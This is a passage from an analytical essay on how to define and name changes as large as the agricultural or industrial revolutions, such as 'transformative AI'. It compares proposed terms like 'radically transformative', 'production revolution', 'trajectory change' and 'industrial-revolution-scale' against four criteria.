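Defenders of the yardstick can reply that it was never meant to be a measurement. We can call a whale and a redwood enormous without deciding which is bigger, and still see that a dog doesn't belong in the same class. Karnofsky cared that both changes were fundamental and permanent, and many historians would agree that they were. Komlos (2003), in *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap*, writes that industrialisation "changed the very basis of our existence". Garfinkel uses the comparison too, despite doubting that the old growth data show a long acceleration. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) thinks that if AI replaced human labour in most fields, the closest historical analogues would be the Neolithic and industrial revolutions.

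The claim that these changes were permanent is especially well supported. Once farming had multiplied the population, people could not go back to foraging, because wild land would have fed only a fraction of them. Today's population depends on industrial fertiliser and transport in much the same way. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone show that a definition can start from practically irreversible change without putting farming, industry and nuclear weapons on one numerical scale. The low figures for British growth don't undermine this kind of comparison, because a way of life can disappear for good over a century of modest growth.

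This reply handles the easy cases, explaining why Muehlhauser could leave out a cure for cancer and why most people would include human extinction. It helps less with other broad and permanent changes that the definition does not mention. Childe's urban revolution gave people cities, writing and organised states, and no large society has gone back to living without them. If breadth and permanence are what matter, it seems to belong on the list, which would then have three transitions instead of two. Muehlhauser's charts cannot rule it out, because they start in 1000 BCE, when cities were already more than two thousand years old. To exclude it, one would have to say that it was smaller than the other two, which requires a way to measure size.

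A rough comparison also makes a forecast hard to check. Judges would probably agree on whether it came true if the change were overwhelming or trivial. But the people who most need a definition expect something in between, such as growth of 7% a year or the automation of half of all office work.

### What "or" means in the definition

In Karnofsky's phrase "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution", the second "or" can be read in two ways. A "comparable" change seems to need to match only one of the revolutions, while a "more significant" change seems to need to exceed both. Similarly, a girl who is as tall as her brother or her sister need only match one of them, but if she is taller than her brother or her sister, most listeners will assume that she is taller than both.

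If matching one is enough, the smaller revolution sets the minimum, and which one is smaller depends on the measure.

| Measure | Agricultural revolution | Industrial revolution | Easier to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth compared with the previous mode, by Hanson's preferred formula | About 250 times as fast | About 140 times as fast | Industrial |
| Growth rate of world output that followed | Under 0.1% a year | About 3% a year since 1900 | Agricultural |
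| Health of the average person | Probably worse for a long time | About 36 years more life expectancy | Agricultural |

Some of these minimums are absurd. The world economy already grows more than thirty times as fast as it did under farming, so an ordinary year would meet the agricultural standard for growth. A change that made people a few inches shorter could match the early effects of farming on health. People who use the definition instead have in mind the largest effects of each revolution, which are population and settlement for farming and income and health for industry, and they switch between measures without saying so.

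Requiring a change to match both revolutions would remove the low minimums but create others that no event could meet. A change would have to make the world economy grow at least 250 times as fast as before, which even the industrial revolution did not do. At today's growth rate, that would mean output multiplying more than eightfold every year.

Muehlhauser avoids most of this by using mainly the industrial revolution, with stated years and measures. A similar definition might require a change in world health, income and freedom as large as the one between 1760 and 2000. People could still disagree about how to combine the three measures, but they would be discussing the same event. This definition would drop the agricultural revolution as a benchmark, though a writer could keep it by adding a separate test, such as a comparable rise in the number of people the world can support.

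## Proposed names for change on this scale

Even a precise definition needs a short name, because a phrase like "a change in world health, income and freedom as large as the one between 1760 and 2000" is too long to repeat. A writer can keep "transformative" and define it, qualify it with another word, or replace it, as Muehlhauser hoped somebody would.

A good name would meet four criteria. The name alone should give a newcomer roughly the right idea of the size of the change. It should cover changes for the worse, since Karnofsky's list of candidates for such change included pandemics and worst-case climate change. It should leave the cause open, because his list also included shifts in cultural values. And it should not already have an established meaning that readers could confuse with the new one.

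"Transformative" fails the tests of size and competing meanings because most people already use it for much smaller changes. It does better on the other two tests, outcomes and causes. The word sounds a little like praise, but a pandemic can be transformative in ordinary English, and nothing about the word suggests machines or money. A replacement has to convey size more clearly without narrowing the range of causes and outcomes.

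### Names for a level above "transformative"

Two of the proposals were explicitly meant to clarify the vocabulary, and both kept the word "transformative". In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe reserved "revolutionary impacts" for the largest changes so that "transformative" could cover smaller ones as well. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone added "radically" to "transformative" for changes equal to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. They think the breadth of "transformative AI" usefully draws attention to many kinds of system but leaves people unclear about what counts.

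Garfinkel uses "revolutionary technology" for something beyond a general purpose technology. He expects AI to become a general purpose technology, like electricity or the digital computer. He says such technologies typically lead to broad economic, military and political "transformations", which usually unfold very gradually. He argues that AI could also be a revolutionary technology if it replaces most human labour, and he compares that case with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

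Makrehchi classes the industrial revolution as a "transformation" and uses "singularity" for a more drastic break, so his term requires a larger change than Karnofsky's. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, as output does on Roodman's curve. Many readers will instead think of AI that improves itself beyond human control, a meaning that would not cover a pandemic.

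Garfinkel, Makrehchi, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone all use some form of "transform" for the lower level. This is a modest argument for renaming, because a reader who goes from Karnofsky to any of them will find his term used for a smaller change.

But writers use "revolutionary" inconsistently. The economist Carlota Perez (2024) describes how plastics, nylon and synthetic rubber spread through every industry, displaced many skills and destroyed the economies of several countries that exported natural materials. She calls synthetic materials "a revolutionary technology" but denies that they were a "technological revolution". Garfinkel, by contrast, uses "revolutionary" for something that could start a revolution. Dafoe, writing in the same handbook as Garfinkel, says the cumulative impact of general purpose technologies "can be revolutionary", and gives the printing press, the railway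 and the computer as examples. Four years earlier, he had used the word only for the largest changes.

"Revolutionary technology" also refers to a cause, and only one kind of cause, so it leaves out a worldwide change in values.

### Names from other fields

The remaining candidates come from people who were not trying to replace "transformative". Leonid Grinin uses "production revolution" to divide history into periods. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Historical Process* (Grinin and Grinin, 2015) describes four ways of producing things (hunter-gatherer, craft-agrarian, trade-industrial and scientific-cybernetic), with a production revolution between each and the next. Each revolution brings new resources, vigorous growth in output and population, and "substantial complications to society". *Global Technological Perspectives* (Grinin and Grinin) claims that these revolutions had more far-reaching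 consequences than any other change in technology or production. The term is therefore meant for changes of about the right size, and a newcomer can at least guess that it refers to something large.

The term "production revolution" can be confusing because its users count different revolutions. The Grinins count three, and they date the third, the Cybernetic Revolution, from 1950 and expect it to last until the 2060s or 2070s. It is a shift to systems that regulate themselves with little or no human intervention, of which pilotless aircraft and artificial hearts are early examples. They expect its final phase to start with medicine in the 2030s or 2040s. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone borrowed the term but applied it only to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If someone now predicted "another production revolution by 2050", it would be the third in history on Gruetzemacher and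 Whittlestone's count. A follower of the Grinins would think either that it started in 1950 or that the forecaster expects a fourth before the third has finished.

The Grinins also date the industrial revolution from the late fifteenth century, when shipping and water-powered machinery developed, so it lasts about 350 years in their account, compared with seventy in Muehlhauser's. They hold that technology is the most fundamental cause of moving from one historical stage to the next, which leaves little room for a war or a political change. In *Production Revolutions and Periodization of History*, Grinin accepts that every way of dividing history is one-sided and departs from reality to some extent. A historian can reasonably accept this one-sidedness, but it is a drawback in a name that people with different theories have to share.

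The economic historian Joel Mokyr called the industrial revolution a "phase transition", and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote him approvingly. In physics, a phase transition is a change such as freezing. Water cooled from 20°C to 1°C is still liquid, but cooling it a little further turns it to ice. Mokyr was describing a feedback between scientific knowledge and practical technique. For example, Volta's battery gave chemists a tool for isolating new elements, and such discoveries in turn supported new techniques. Earlier inventions had often changed one industry, after which progress slowed. Once the feedback was strong enough to sustain itself, the way the economy behaved changed permanently.

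"Phase transition" covers changes for the worse and changes with any cause. But it doesn't indicate size, since a melting ice cube also goes through a phase transition. The term also implies that the rules of growth changed, which is disputed in economic history. Someone who accepts Roodman's smooth curve can agree that industrialisation changed life enormously, but not that the rules changed. People should be able to agree on a name for the size of a change before they agree on its dynamics.

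Hanson's "growth mode" has a similar drawback, because it implies that growth settles at a new steady rate. The term fits the period after a change better than the change itself, and in business English "in growth mode" just means that a company is expanding.

"Trajectory change" comes from Beckstead, who in 2013 pictured the world's development as a set of graphs showing how things like wealth, technology and happiness change over time. The EA Forum wiki entry *Trajectory change* defines the term as "a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future". The change can be good or bad, can have any cause, and need not be large. Beckstead's examples include preventing human extinction and, on a much smaller scale, losing a well-loved species of dolphin.

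The term "trajectory change" may not even include the industrial revolution. Beckstead distinguished trajectory changes from events that merely speed up development. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, and the world would have ended up in much the same place. Similarly, if another country would have industrialised a century later without Britain, with the same eventual result, then the British industrial revolution was an enormous acceleration but not a trajectory change in this sense. Nobody knows whether that would have happened, and a name for changes as large as the industrial revolution shouldn't depend on the answer. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "trajectory changes" differently, for the bends in graphs like Muehlhauser's, and in that sense the industrial revolution is the best example.

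The table applies the four tests to each name. Each verdict is a judgment about how a reader would understand the name without a definition, except where a cell mentions one.

| Name | Conveys the size? | Covers bad outcomes? | Leaves the cause open? | Free of other meanings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative | No | Yes, but can sound like praise | Yes | No |
| Radically transformative | Partly | Yes | Yes, but its definition covers only AI | Mostly |
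| Revolutionary technology | No | Yes | No | No |
| Singularity | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Production revolution | Partly | Poorly | No | Partly |
| Phase transition | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Growth mode | No | Poorly | Yes | No |
| Trajectory change | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Industrial-revolution-scale | Better than the others | Yes | Mostly | Partly |

### The two closest candidates

"Radically transformative" and the plain phrase "industrial-revolution-scale" are the best of the proposed names. "Radically" works well in a document that also uses "transformative" by itself, because the contrast shows that there is a higher level. Without that contrast, it only adds emphasis, and the name could describe a change as small as reorganizing a payroll department. "Industrial-revolution-scale" gives readers something to compare the change with, and writers can attach it to any noun, including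 "catastrophe".

Readers can still misunderstand the comparison. Muehlhauser found that most newcomers misunderstood Karnofsky's definition even though it named both revolutions. Readers used to Kishtainy's list of three industrial revolutions would have to ask which one the writer meant. *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* (1997) compares recent change with the British industrial revolution only after "adjusting for scale". In that usage, industrial revolutions can differ in size, so the term cannot also serve as a unit of size.

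Comparisons can also be exaggerated. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone begin with Google head Sundar Pichai's remark that AI is "more profound than fire or electricity", and later ask what that would mean. Taken literally, the remark is a larger claim than most forecasts of transformative change.

Adding dates solves much of this. A writer could say once that "industrial-revolution-scale" means as large as the whole change in human life between 1760 and 2000, then use the short phrase after that. The dates exclude the narrower meanings and keep the benchmark from growing with the modern economy. The phrase is still clumsy, and "industrial" still suggests machinery, but it seems the best choice for readers outside the field. Specialists who already use Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels can keep using "radically transformative" with little loss.

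### One forecast in three vocabularies

A forecaster using "transformative" in Karnofsky's sense might write, "There is a 10% chance that transformative change will begin by 2050." Her 10% could combine 6 percentage points for a lasting economic boom due to new technology, 3 for a catastrophe that ends civilisation, and 1 for a permanent world dictatorship under which the economy grows as before.

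If she adapts Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's term, she might write about the chance "that a radically transformative technology will exist by 2050". Their definition requires a technology with the potential for broad, extreme and practically irreversible effects, even if those effects never happen. She would have to exclude a natural pandemic but include any technology that could have changed the world and that governments then banned, so her 10% might go up or down.

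In Hanson's vocabulary, she could estimate the chance "that the world economy will enter a new growth mode by 2050". That would be a lasting change in one measurable quantity, and only the boom counts, so her figure falls to 6%. She also has to decide what "enter" means, because on the simpler version of Hanson's model, the industrial mode did not become the largest part of the economy until 1903, long after the first mills.

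With the plain phrase, she would write about the chance "that a change for better or worse, as large as the one between 1760 and 2000, will begin by 2050", which is closest to her original meaning. The boom and the catastrophe both count if they eventually change life that much, which gives her at least 9%. The dictatorship is harder to classify because it could wipe out all the political freedom gained since 1760 without affecting health or income. She would have to say how much weight freedom, health and income each get before she could add the last percentage point.

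Her beliefs are the same in every version. If she changed vocabulary without changing her number, she would be making a different forecast.

### The case against renaming

People have used "transformative" in Karnofsky's sense for ten years. Coefficient Giving has a fund with "Transformative AI" in its name, and economists have built a research agenda around the phrase. If the field adopted a new name, anyone comparing a forecast from 2030 with Karnofsky's from 2016 would first have to check that the two names meant the same thing. Some writers would keep the old name, so newcomers would have to learn both.

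*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review by the law and AI think tank LawAI, found 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI. It doesn't recommend a single term for everyone, since different terms may suit different purposes.

A new name could also drift as "transformative" did. People describing smaller changes are drawn to any short name for the largest ones, because it makes their subject sound more important. Careful writers also change what terms mean. Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme kind of trajectory change, but some later writers use the term only for other ways of improving the long-term future. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone borrowed "production revolution", which had covered three revolutions, and applied it to two. Specialists are the main users of these terms, so a popular replacement for "transformative" would probably drift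 at least as much.

The argument from drift is strong against a catchy new label but weaker against a plain phrase with dates, which few people would want to put in a slogan and which includes part of its own definition. The argument from continuity is weaker than it looks because the existing literature uses "transformative" in more than one sense. A search for "transformative AI" turns up both the economists' lower threshold and Karnofsky's much larger change. Keeping the word makes these works easy to find together, but it also makes them look more comparable than they are.

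A funder can get most of the benefit of renaming its programme, without the disadvantages, by keeping the name and putting the plain phrase, with dates, beside "transformative" wherever newcomers are likely to first see the word.

LawAI points out that courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so they might not read "transformative AI" as experts do. A legislature could add a narrowing definition, which excludes part of a word's usual meaning. But a law that depends on the wrong term can be hard to correct, and LawAI thinks regulators usually do better to define AI by its capabilities or its effects on society. Even precise definitions need updating. In the 1990s, American export rules set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to revise it six times within a decade.
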